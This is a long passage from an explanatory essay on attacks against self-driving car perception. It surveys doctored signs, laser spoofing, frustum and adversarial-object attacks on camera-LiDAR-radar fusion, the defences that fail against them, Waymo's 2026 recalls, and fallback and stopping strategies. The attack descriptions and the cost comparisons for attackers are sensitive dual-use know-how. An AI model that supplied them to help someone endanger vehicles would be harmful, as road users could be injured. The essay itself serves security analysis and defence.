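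A crafted sign may not be more deniable than a knocked-down one. Schneier quotes the summary of the 2017 sticker research, which describes patterns that "mimic vandalism or art" so that passers-by don't suspect anything. But a sticker stays on the sign for investigators to find, and the car's cameras may have recorded it, whereas the wind could have blown down a fallen sign. False laser or radio signals are probably more deniable than stickers, because they leave nothing behind at the scene.

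Distance matters partly because it affects the attacker's risk of getting caught. Someone who drops an object from a bridge has to be on the bridge when the car passes, whereas someone who transmits a false signal may be across the street or in another vehicle. However, an attacker who alters a road sign can leave before the car arrives, and so can one who removes it, so distance gives no reason to prefer altering it. A rifle also works from a long way off, so a state that doesn't mind a death looking like murder has little reason to aim a laser at a car's LiDAR instead.

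The comparison changes again if the attacker targets several junctions. Suppose $9,900 of the crafted sign's preparation cost pays for designing the pattern, and each copy then costs $100. For the attacker who would lose $100,000 if caught, each crafted sign after the first adds $2,100, including the risk of being caught, while each removed sign adds $5,100. Removing signs costs less in total for up to three junctions. The crafted pattern costs less for four or more, and about half as much for 20. This assumes that the pattern works equally well everywhere and that the police don't connect the incidents, and both assumptions are generous to the attacker.

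A crafted sign may also last longer. A missing stop sign endangers human drivers too, so someone will probably report it. Human drivers have no reason to report a sign that only software misreads, so it can stay in place until somebody works out why the cars keep getting it wrong.

### Human drivers as the comparison

Most of these methods would also work on a human driver. Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage, disguises, smoke, mirrors and hostile lighting all deceive human eyes. A bright light dazzles a driver, someone waving confidently enough can send traffic the wrong way down a one-way street, and a heavy object dropped from a bridge is dangerous whoever is driving. Another comment on Schneier's post quotes a 1997 *Washington Post* report about three friends who stole road signs to decorate their mobile home. Soon afterwards, a truck hit a car at a junction where a stop sign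 was missing, killing the three teenagers in the car.

The thieves had wanted decorations, so causing such a crash takes no skill or even intent to hurt anyone. Society tolerates the risk because such crashes are rare and most people don't want to kill strangers. If that reluctance protects human drivers, it should protect passengers in self-driving cars about as well. The useful comparison is then whether a self-driving car is easier to harm than an ordinary car in the same place.

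A single self-driving car at a single junction may well be no more vulnerable than a human driver, but the comparison gets worse for self-driving cars when one method works on a whole fleet. A human driver who has been fooled once will probably be more careful, while the cars will keep making the same mistake until the company changes their software.

A 2017 opinion piece in MIT Technology Review took the opposite side from Gilmer and colleagues. It suggested that unemployed drivers or bored teenagers might dazzle robotaxis with laser pointers, and predicted that a few accidents would be enough to halt the deployment of driverless vehicles. If that is right, an attacker might want to discredit a whole company. Ordinary violence is badly suited to this because people blame whoever throws a brick through a robotaxi's window, whereas they blame the manufacturer if the robotaxi drives through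 a stop sign for no visible reason.

### Failures without an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on what attackers prefer. Stop signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. No software recognises every sign. Designers therefore have to build a car that stays safe when sign recognition fails. Such a car should also cope with most doctored signs.

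Gilmer and colleagues add that a defence can cause more errors than it prevents. Many defences against subtle changes also make the software less accurate on ordinary images, which are nearly all a car records. In a comparison reproduced in their paper, a classifier with one such defence made fewer errors overall than an undefended one only if an attacker was present at least 7.1 percent of the time. Far fewer than 7 percent of road signs are doctored, so by that measure the defence would not be worthwhile for a car.

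The comparison counts every error equally, but an attacker can choose the errors that do the most harm, so the break-even point depends strongly on the harm per error. If an error during an attack did 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the break-even point would fall to about 0.08 percent, which is still a lot of doctored signs.

Waymo's experience in 2026 is a good test of the claim that designers will have to deal with natural errors anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.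 Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it decided to recall all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

Nobody had tampered with the signs or cones, which were real and in plain view, although anyone could have moved a cone. The filing gives two causes: the cars failed to recognise construction zones, and they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better sensors would not have fixed the second problem, because it lies in how the car weighs one danger against another.

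Waymo updated the software in every affected car between June 16 and June 29. The new version made the cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them when they detected they might be in one. But the problem came back, and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* lists eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered a construction zone on a Bay Area freeway. The next day, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

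California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over incidents in May. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides but continued rides on city streets. On November 19 it filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. It was still working on a permanent fix for the problem with closed lanes.

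The other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer signalled. Something then briefly hid the officer from the car, and a collision followed. A human driver would normally remember the signal and wait. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), said automated vehicles are still safer than human drivers but often can't understand context.

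These events support Gilmer and colleagues' priorities. Ordinary cones and closure signs caused Waymo more trouble in 2026 than any crafted pattern is known to have, so a safety engineer with a limited budget had good reason to work on construction zones first. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, which suggests that a car can badly misjudge a scene and still avoid hitting anything, but eleven incidents are too few to rule out luck.

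The same events make the argument less reassuring than it may seem, because designers may not have dealt with the natural errors they need to handle. Waymo had the recordings, full access to its own software and a strong commercial reason to solve the problem, but it recurred within months. Similarly, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the cases in which Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses came after the company said it had deployed a fix.

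Even a car that copes well with natural errors might not cope with deliberate ones, because natural errors are scattered. Suppose a car misses one stop sign in 10,000, and on one approach in 100 the cross traffic is close enough for that to cause a crash. If the two are unrelated, a crash happens once in a million approaches, which a company might accept. At a junction where an attacker has made the sign unreadable to the car, the rate is one in 100. It is higher still if the attacker can wait for a truck. (These numbers are invented as well.)

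In the paper, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors' argument that software which makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. He wrote that, for security, the number of possible errors often matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between different systems. The seven cars on May 18 all made the same mistake. A commenter on Schneier's post had predicted that, with millions of cars on the road, a splash of paint or a stuck leaf would sooner or later cause an error, which other people could then copy without any knowledge of machine learning.

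### Why defence is still worth paying for

Defending perception may still be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can always do some damage. Several reasons to defend it follow from the argument about costs itself.

Attacking a sensor is sometimes the simplest method. Gilmer and colleagues compare knocking down a sign with an elaborate machine-learning attack, but shining a laser pointer at a camera takes no more expertise than knocking down the sign. If a cheap light can blind a camera at a bad moment, fixing that weakness should be a high priority.

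Raising the cost of the cheapest attack also reduces the number of people who will attack. In the example above, fixing the signs more firmly raised the cost of causing a crash from $5,100 to $10,100. A state would hardly notice the difference, but an attacker who valued the crash at $8,000 would give up. Pranksters have little patience and almost no budget, so modest obstacles may deter most of them.

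An imperfect defence can be useful for the same reason. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often deploy software to detect malicious programs, knowing that a motivated attacker could fool it. The software still helps if fooling it requires changes that are hard to make, or if the likely attackers have little to gain. They also praise work on a spam filter that caught a trick spammers were actually using, misspelling suspicious words, even though email providers still have no perfect filter.

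Simple attacks also face defences unrelated to perception. Witnesses notice someone throwing bricks, road crews replace missing signs, and courts punish people who drop things from bridges. These defences work less well against a false signal that nobody sees or a pattern that only software misreads. A brick also can't replace an attack that works on every car in a fleet and looks like the manufacturer's fault. Spending on perception is most valuable against attacks of that kind, even though it doesn't make throwing a brick any harder.

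## The argument that independent sensors make attacks impractical

A carmaker can accept both of these arguments and still say that security is good enough if an attack takes more effort and money than it is worth to the attacker. On this view, the best way to make attacks harder and more expensive is to give the car several kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. To hide a stopped van, an attacker then has to make the camera, LiDAR and radar all show an empty road while the car approaches.

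*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states the assumption behind this view before challenging it. The assumption is that as long as an attack leaves one source of information untouched, some method of combining the sensors could use that source to detect or prevent the attack. Even if such a method is possible, a particular car's software may not use it. The assumption is also a little too strong, because one unaffected sensor can reveal a conflict but, as the 2*f* + 1 count showed, can't always show which sensor is right.

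Researchers who have attacked sensor fusion provide some of the best evidence that it is hard to attack. Zhu, Miao and colleagues considered running published attacks on the camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024). The attacker would need stickers on the target vehicle, several drones hovering in the right places and a radio transmitter. Some radar attacks require timing accurate to less than a billionth of a second, and others work only from a fixed distance and angle. Earlier experimenters had therefore wired their transmitter to the radar or kept both still. Zhu and colleagues called it "almost mission impossible" to find the right moment on a road and keep the attacks synchronised for long enough.

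Waymo argues for mixed sensors on safety grounds. After more than 200 million miles, it calls them "indispensable" because each type makes up for weaknesses in the others, for instance in bad weather. Waymo also says its newest cameras can pick out details in deep shadow even with high beams or emergency lights shining straight at them, which would presumably help against someone with a bright lamp. But a person is harder to defend against than weather, because an attacker could try to give the cameras and LiDAR matching false readings, whereas fog may blind a camera but doesn't make the LiDAR report the same error.

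### How fusion combines the sensors

In late fusion, each sensor's software finds objects separately, and the system then matches them. It needs a rule for when only one sensor's software finds a van. Cao and colleagues note that Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, use hand-written rules, which are easier to debug than a neural network and let engineers build in safety requirements directly.

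The attacker's chances depend heavily on the choice of rule. Suppose an attack on any one of three sensors works 20 percent of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others. The attacker's chances under each rule are then as follows.

| Rule | Chance of hiding a real van | Chance of faking a van |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if any sensor detects a van | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Brake if at least two sensors do | 10.4% | 10.4% |
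| Brake only if all three do | 48.8% | 0.8% |

Rules that make a real van harder to hide also make it easier to fool the car with a fake one. Hitting a van is usually worse than braking for nothing, so a designer has good reason to let any single sensor trigger the brakes, but that rule helps an attacker who only wants to stop the car. The calculation also assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently of one another. If one object deceived all three sensors at once 20 percent of the time, the chance of hiding the van would be 20 percent under every rule.

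Early fusion combines camera and LiDAR data before detecting objects, so there are no separate detections to compare. As Khan and colleagues describe it, the software uses the positions of the camera and the LiDAR on the car to work out where each laser point belongs in the image. Neural networks turn the image and the points into numerical features, such as edges and clusters, and line them up on a shared grid, often a view of the scene from above. A final network then detects objects in the combined grid. If the camera's features suggest a van and the LiDAR's don't, the system doesn't record the disagreement unless engineers add a separate check. The final network gives the van a higher or lower confidence score, depending on how much it learned in training to rely on each sensor.

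In another approach, cascaded fusion, the software finds objects with one sensor and then examines the other sensors' data only in those places. If the first sensor misses the van, the software may never examine the van's echoes.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much several published systems rely on each sensor. They altered scenes in ways that affected mainly one sensor, recorded the largest change in the system's final confidence that a vehicle was there, and scaled the results to add up to 100 percent. These are six of the seven systems they tested. They call systems that merge features in the way just described "feature-level."

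| System | Fusion | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Late | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| BEVFusion | Feature-level | 19% | 81% | not used |
| RadarNet | Feature-level | not used | 90% | 10% |
| CRFNet | Feature-level | 77% | not used | 23% |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 72% | 19% | 9% |
| RRPN | Cascaded | 1% | not used | 99% |

Only WBFusion relies on its sensors about equally. An attacker could treat RRPN almost as a radar-only system, although it also has a camera. Zhou (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five camera-radar systems and also found uneven robustness, which Zhou attributes to a strong dependence on the camera and to how the software filters and weights the sparser radar data. Cheng, Choi and colleagues, in *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), attacked camera-LiDAR systems through the camera alone because it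 is cheaper to attack, even though researchers consider it less important than the LiDAR.

### What consistency checks catch and miss

The simplest check is whether different sensors detect the same object in the same place. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested how well fusion does this without added defences. They simulated an attacker who injects false laser points in the shape of a car, regardless of what the camera records. Three widely used fusion systems generally accepted the false car less than 5 percent of the time. Another system, EPNet, did worse, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

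This check can miss false points that lie in the same direction as a real object, because a single camera records direction but not distance. A van two metres wide at 30 metres fills the same width of the image as a four-metre-wide one at 60 metres. The camera's box therefore fits an object anywhere inside a pyramid that starts at the lens and widens as it passes through the van (a section of such a pyramid is called a frustum). If an attacker puts false laser points inside this pyramid, behind the real van, both sensors still detect something in that direction, and the software may accept the false distance.

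Radar would give the car another measurement of distance, but none of the systems in that study used it. Two cameras set apart can also measure distance. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that a published defence that uses such cameras would still miss the attack, because it compares distances at only a few points, but they didn't test this.

Other defences check for physical impossibilities. A solid van blocks laser pulses, so if many laser points lie behind a detected van, the van is probably false. A defence called CARLO applies this rule and catches crude phantoms close to the car, but in Hallyburton and colleagues' tests at least 92 percent of the successful frustum attacks got past it. The team also added false points behind real vehicles 50 metres away, which made CARLO reject the vehicles as phantoms in more than 40 percent of simulated attempts. Another defence checks for the empty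 "shadow" that a real object leaves in LiDAR data. The team's reconstruction of it missed between 58 and 91 percent of the attacks on fusion systems and wrongly rejected at least 64 percent of real objects, which is far too many for use in a car.

Checks over time rely on the fact that vans don't jump. Tracking software predicts where an object should be in the next frame and compares the prediction with the new measurement. Hallyburton and colleagues' tracker calculated

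*g* = *z*ᵀ*Q*⁻¹*z*

where *z* is the difference between measurement and prediction, and *Q* describes the uncertainty in that difference. The tracker discarded a measurement if *g* exceeded a limit that 99 percent of genuine measurements would meet. For distance alone, this means discarding anything more than about 2.6 standard deviations from the prediction. If the standard deviation is half a metre, the tracker will accept a van predicted at 30 metres anywhere between 28.7 and 31.3.

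That is enough to catch a van that seems to jump 30 metres, but not one that seems to drift. In one simulated sequence, the attacker moved false points gradually over two seconds, so that a phantom car seemed to accelerate across a junction towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of the ten false detections and predicted a collision about a second later. In another sequence, one second of false data made the car ahead seem to pull away on a motorway, which would lead the victim's cruise control to close the gap.

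Checks over time can also help an attacker who wants to hide something. Suppose the tracker ignores an object until it has appeared in three of the last five frames. If the sensors detect a real van in only 10 percent of frames, and detections are independent from frame to frame, the van meets that condition less than 1 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues give this as one reason an occasional correct detection might not prevent a crash.

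A map gives the car information that someone at the roadside can't change, and Waymo treats its maps as another input alongside its sensors. A map can reveal that a stop sign is missing or that a phantom van is inside a wall. But it can't help the car tell a phantom van from a real one in an ordinary lane, because it doesn't show whether a van has just stopped there. A fake temporary stop sign could also pass as real, because the car has to obey genuine ones that aren't on the map yet.

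Cars could also exchange sensor reports by radio. If an attacker aims a laser at one car, another car nearby should still detect an empty road. Tsai and colleagues point out that this fails when no other vehicle is in range, and they list forged messages between vehicles as another kind of attack. Exchanging reports also wouldn't help much against a doctored sign, since cars with the same software would probably confirm each other's mistake.

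Tsai and colleagues object to adding more sensors of one type because an attacker who knows the type can deceive the extra ones too. This objection is weaker for lasers than for doctored signs, because an attacker with a laser has to hit each LiDAR separately, and Waymo's cars carry four. Cao and colleagues suggest that extra cameras and LiDARs in different positions might make even an adversarial object harder to design, because it would have to work from several angles at once, but they did not test this.

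### Attacks designed to defeat fusion

Cao and colleagues were the first to attack fused camera and LiDAR perception with a single object. An object's shape affects both its image and its laser echoes, so an attacker can deceive both sensors with one object and has nothing to synchronise. The team took digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, and used an optimisation program to shift their surfaces by a few centimetres until neither sensor's software detected them. The attack required full knowledge of the software.

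They then digitally inserted the objects into 100 recorded driving scenes, seven metres ahead of the car, about the braking distance at 25 mph. Both sensors' software missed the object in 91 to 100 percent of the scenes, depending on the object and the software. When neither sensor detects the object, no rule for combining their results can help. Random dents of about the same size worked in only 8 percent of scenes, so ordinary damage to a cone would rarely be enough. Objects designed for one combination of software worked on other combinations about 75 percent of the time, so an attacker without the car's exact software would still have a fair chance.

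The paper's 100 percent crash rate comes from a simulator, where a car running Apollo drove at 30 km/h along a single-lane road. It hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but stopped for an ordinary cone every time. Hitting a plastic cone might do little harm, so the risk depends on the attacker making the cone more dangerous to hit.

The physical tests were more limited. The team drove a real LiDAR-equipped car around a printed cube, and the LiDAR software detected the cube in only one of 108 frames. They then lost access to the car and never tested a camera on it. They tested the two sensors together only on a miniature road, with a phone camera and a cone about 15 centimetres tall, and the attack worked at 18 of 20 positions. None of the tests included radar.

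Hallyburton and colleagues attacked the same pair of sensors without tampering with the camera or knowing anything about the software. They simulated more than 75 million frustum attacks on recorded scenes, with up to 200 false points each. In one example, 20 false points outweighed the 238 real ones from a car. For nearly every vehicle between 15 and 60 metres away, some attack made the software detect a phantom, though one fusion system was more resistant beyond 40 metres. This result overstates an attacker's chances on the road, because it counts a vehicle as vulnerable if any one of many combinations of point count and distance worked, and a real attacker can't try them all on the same frame.

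The team also altered recorded sensor data and ran it through Apollo, which braked hard and stopped in its lane. In a physical test, they used a laser to create false points at varying distances behind a real car, but both the laser and the victim's LiDAR were stationary. Equipment used to attack a moving car would have to track the car and stay aimed at its LiDAR. Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had fully demonstrated this at the time.

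Zhu and colleagues also targeted radar. They placed small boards near a target car, angled to reflect radar waves away from the approaching vehicle. The boards also disturbed the LiDAR data and carried a colour pattern that misled the camera software. The boards emitted nothing, so the attacker had no signals to synchronise. As in Cao and colleagues' work, the attackers knew the software completely, and they could also choose the scene.

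In two scenes, drones held two boards in place while a real test car with one sensor of each type drove towards the target, from 30 metres away to five. Software for all three sensors missed the target in 90 percent of 351 frames. Without the boards, each sensor had detected it at least 97 percent of the time. The target stayed hidden until the car was within 15 metres, and in the last five metres of the approach it appeared in only 24 percent of frames. Results were similar at every speed from 5 to 20 mph, and boards disguised as advertisements on the target car worked about as well as the drones. The test car never crashed. Zhu and colleagues report crashes that happened when they fed the perception results into Apollo's planning software, which drove into the target in both scenes.

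The same study gives good evidence for fusion. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier attack on cameras and LiDAR in 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar. The attack used a printed object on the target's roof, which hid the target from the camera in 99 percent of scenes and from the LiDAR in about half. The radar still detected the target every time, so the attack never succeeded under a rule that accepts any sensor's detection. The boards themselves worked in only 1 percent of scenes when the team placed them at random.

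Defences against these objects helped only partly. The best one Cao and colleagues tried, smoothing the sensor data before the software analysed it, still let 66 percent of attacks succeed. Zhu and colleagues retrained their software to depend less on the places where boards do the most harm, which reduced the attacks' success rate to 50 percent.

### The state of the research in 2026

Few other researchers have attacked sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven attacked fusion, and three of those did so through a single type of sensor. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. Sixteen proposed defences based on fusion, often with no evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

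Such a small number is hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of the experiments. Researchers have to synchronise attacks on several sensors, which takes expensive equipment and several kinds of expertise, and they seldom have access to commercial fusion software. A criminal group would face much the same obstacles, which supports the case for fusion, but a state could overcome most of them.

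Khan and colleagues also proposed their own combined attack, in which an infrared laser creates a false pedestrian in the camera image while false LiDAR points appear in the same place. They tested it only digitally, by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded image and adding a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. They give no success rate and show only one result, in which the software detected the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car farther away. They acknowledge that infrared filters in car cameras, scattering in the air and the timing of LiDAR pulses could make the attack harder in practice.

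A more basic problem is that the test may not have involved fusion. Khan and colleagues call the software they tested, PointPillars, a fusion model, but Hallyburton and colleagues list it as LiDAR-only. If it used only LiDAR data here too, the pasted picture had no effect, and the result is not evidence about fusion.

### Whether fusion raises the cost of an attack

Khan and colleagues conclude that attackers exploit the redundancy that was supposed to make cars safe. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that fusion adds new points of attack in the software that aligns the sensors' data, projects it into a common view and makes a decision. Both are right that fusion software is a target, and a badly designed system can depend so heavily on one sensor that the others add little protection. But removing fusion wouldn't necessarily make a car safer. Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum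 attack also worked on all three LiDAR-only systems they tested, so fusion failed to remove that weakness but didn't create it.

Fusion stopped most of the simpler attacks. Most of the crude LiDAR phantoms failed once the software also used a camera, and the rooftop object failed once it used radar. The successful attacks on several sensors all relied on detailed knowledge of the software. That knowledge may be hard to get, but an attacker has to acquire it only once. After that, a printed cone or a patterned board needs no precise timing, and the attacker can copy it cheaply. Fusion therefore probably adds much more work to developing an attack than to repeating it. That should defeat most pranksters, but it may not deter a state, or a criminal group that can obtain a finished design.

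Zhu and colleagues also disproved the strongest version of the argument, that nobody could deceive all three types of sensor at once on a moving car. They deceived all three at speeds of up to 20 mph, in scenes they had chosen and against software they knew.

None of these experiments used a deployed robotaxi. The test car had one camera, one LiDAR and one radar, whereas a sixth-generation Waymo has 23 such sensors with overlapping views. A board that deflects one radar's waves away from it might reflect another radar's waves straight back. But Waymo's descriptions of its sensors don't cover how much weight its software gives each one, what the car does when they disagree, or how often they disagree in ordinary driving. The frequency of disagreement limits how sensitive a consistency check can be without raising constant false alarms. To find out how much protection the extra sensors provide,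 an independent team would have to attack a commercial robotaxi on a closed track, first through one type of sensor and then through several, and record the time and money each attack took.

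## The argument for limiting damage instead of preventing every attack

A carmaker can prepare for a successful attack on its sensors without knowing how often such attacks would succeed. Engineers who take the resilience position assume that some attacks will work, and they design the car so that the usual result is a slow stop instead of a collision. They already design for burst tyres and failed computers in this way. The approach makes crashes rarer and less severe, but some attackers only want to stop the car, and they can still do so easily.

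### One attacked car, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi is driving along a city street at 50 km/h when an attacker uses a laser to hide a stopped van from the robotaxi's LiDAR. The cameras and radar still detect the van.

The car first has to detect that something is wrong. Tsai and colleagues describe a detector that learns what data from normal driving looks like and scores each new sample by how abnormal it is. If the score passes a threshold, the car switches from its main software module to a trusted fallback. In tests on a small research car, the system detected attacks that blinded a depth camera, though blinding is easier to detect than spoofing. If its model of normal driving is inaccurate, the detector will miss attacks or raise false alarms.

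The fallback has to work differently from the main system, because a second copy of the same software, using data from the same LiDAR, would miss the van too. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) cites a similar lesson from nuclear power, where adding identical backup generators doesn't make failure unlikely enough, so plants need generators of different designs.

Once the robotaxi classifies its LiDAR as unreliable, it can continue in a degraded mode. This mode has a narrower operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car is designed to drive), with lower speeds and perhaps no turns across oncoming traffic. The robotaxi slows to 25 km/h and uses its cameras and radar, which are enough for it to brake behind the van.

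If the car can't continue safely even in this mode, it seeks a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) stress that this condition is only the best one available and may still be too risky to count as safe. In an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, a remotely driven car lost its radio link on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it, which was unsafe under their assumptions. A car therefore has to check its surroundings before it stops, so the robotaxi in the example uses its cameras to find a space at the kerb.

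The stopped car then calls a control centre. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the car still does the driving, whereas in remote driving the person steers and brakes. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that one robotaxi company told US lawmakers its operators only advise. The operator must judge from the camera images whether the LiDAR is dirty, broken or under attack. Kröger and Brettin point out that the stopped car's own sensors remain the operator's main source of information. Remote assistance should therefore work well against a doctored sign, which a person can read, and badly against blinded cameras.

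When a car stops itself because of a problem, European rules let it drive on only after a person or the car's own checks confirm that the problem is gone. This works better for faults than for attacks, because an attacker's laser may be off during the check and come back on afterwards.

Finally, the company tries to protect its other cars. It can save the recordings, route cars away from the street, and restrict or update the software everywhere, as Waymo did after its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Protecting the other cars matters most when the attacker has doctored a sign, which might otherwise deceive one car after another. But if a single report can close a street to the whole fleet, an attacker can stop the fleet by deceiving one car. Many cars stopping together also cause more trouble than the same number stopping separately. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 incident, with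 no attacker involved, in which about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the traffic lanes of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets.

### How lower speed limits the harm

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. The table assumes a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

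| | 50 km/h | 25 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction distance | 6.9 m | 3.5 m |
| Braking distance | 13.8 m | 3.4 m |
| Total | 20.7 m | 6.9 m |

Halving the speed cuts the total by two thirds, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

Suppose the attacker hides the van from every sensor until the car is 12 metres away. A car travelling at 25 km/h stops five metres short of the van, while one travelling at 50 km/h hits it at about 40 km/h. If the van stays hidden until impact, the slower car hits it with a quarter of the faster car's energy. The same formula gives a maximum safe speed of about 36 km/h for a car that can rely on its sensors only up to 12 metres ahead.

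Driving slowly limits the harm even from an attack that the car never detects. But a car won't slow down in response to an attack it hasn't detected, so it has this protection only if it was already driving slowly. A taxi company could get the protection everywhere by having its cars always drive slowly, but passengers might well switch to faster taxis.

The formula also leaves out traffic from behind. On a motorway, a slow or stopped car is a hazard. Kröger and Brettin consider a car that has stopped in a motorway lane after a fault. The operator can try to "limp" it to the hard shoulder, but the connection might drop on the way, or the car might swerve into a faster lane. Leaving the car there and moving it may both be unacceptably dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest that cars shouldn't drive themselves where they can't count on an acceptable place to stop. That would make emergency stops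 safer, but it would probably rule out many tunnels, bridges and roads without shoulders.

A stop can harm other people too. Tandon and colleagues describe a robotaxi that stopped in the road, without being attacked, near a fatal mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in 2026. It blocked an ambulance until responders steered it out of the way. Their list of 11 such incidents is a small sample from inconsistent records, so it isn't enough to estimate how often stops do harm.

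### A car that always yields can always be stopped

If a car always stops for people and obstacles, an attacker can stop it by standing in front of it, without needing a false signal. Better sensors don't prevent this, because they make the car detect the person and stop more reliably.

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed this problem using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. At a crossing, the players are a pedestrian and a car. The table gives invented payoffs in seconds, so −5 means a loss worth five seconds of the player's time. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, also measure payoffs in time and suggest that a real collision should count as a loss of millions of seconds for a person, and the table uses one million.

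| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian −5, car −5 | Pedestrian −5, car 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 0, car −5 | Pedestrian −1,000,000, car −1,000,000 |

If the car keeps going with probability *p*, the pedestrian loses an average of 1,000,000*p* seconds by crossing and five by waiting, so the pedestrian should wait whenever *p* is above five in a million. For human drivers, *p* is easily above that. In his summary of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball says pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted.

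If people know that a car never takes the risk, *p* is zero. Pedestrians then have nothing to lose by crossing, so they always cross, and the car loses five seconds every time. On a busy enough street, the car never moves, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Millard-Ball adds that the car must have room to brake. By the figures above, a car doing 50 km/h can stop for someone who steps out 25 metres ahead, but not for someone who steps out ten metres ahead. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) also concludes that pedestrians will hesitate in front of a human driver and cross more boldly in front of an automated car.

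*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models an encounter between a car and a pedestrian as a series of games, because real encounters involve more than one decision. On each turn, both move towards the crossing point, either one square (slow) or two (fast). If they choose different speeds, the faster one goes first. If they choose the same speed, they play again from closer in. The value of each position depends on the positions that can follow it, so the values can be calculated by working backwards from the possible endings, which are a safe crossing and a collision.

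The best strategy for both players is partly random. They become more likely to slow on each turn as they get closer, but there is still a small chance that neither slows and they collide. This risk makes each player willing to yield. The result assumes that the players can signal only through their positions, and Fox and colleagues suggest that other signals could make collisions less likely.

Soni and Fox tested the model by asking 27 people to cross in front of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take very short steps. The vehicle played the game instead of always yielding, but pedestrians still won 57 percent of the contests. They behaved as if a collision were only as bad as a three-second delay, probably because the vehicle could hardly hurt them and a safety operator on board could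 stop it. The operator made three emergency stops. The three pedestrians involved later said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. The setting was artificial, but these three behaved as the theory predicts for someone who knows the vehicle will stop.

The extreme prediction that pedestrians would block driverless cars at every opportunity has not come true. If it had, Waymo's cars couldn't have covered as many miles as they have. Most people presumably hold back because they are polite or don't quite trust the car to stop. An attacker doesn't have to be polite, and can find out whether the cars stop by watching a few of them.

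### Planners that stop for harmless objects

An attacker can sometimes disrupt a self-driving vehicle without blocking the road. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that would make planning software give up a manoeuvre it should have carried out. They built a testing program called PlanFuzz and ran it on three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware.

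For each type of manoeuvre, the team wrote down conditions under which a car should continue, such as every object being outside its lane. PlanFuzz then varied the objects and road users in a simulated scene without breaking those conditions. It used the planner's internal calculations to measure how close each scene came to causing a wrong decision, and kept varying the scenes that came closest.

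The team started with 11,912 scenes and found nine flaws, with at least one in each planner. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently. The ninth could cause an emergency stop. A general-purpose testing program found none of the nine in 24 hours. In one simulation, a car running Autoware was still stopped on a clear road after about half an hour.

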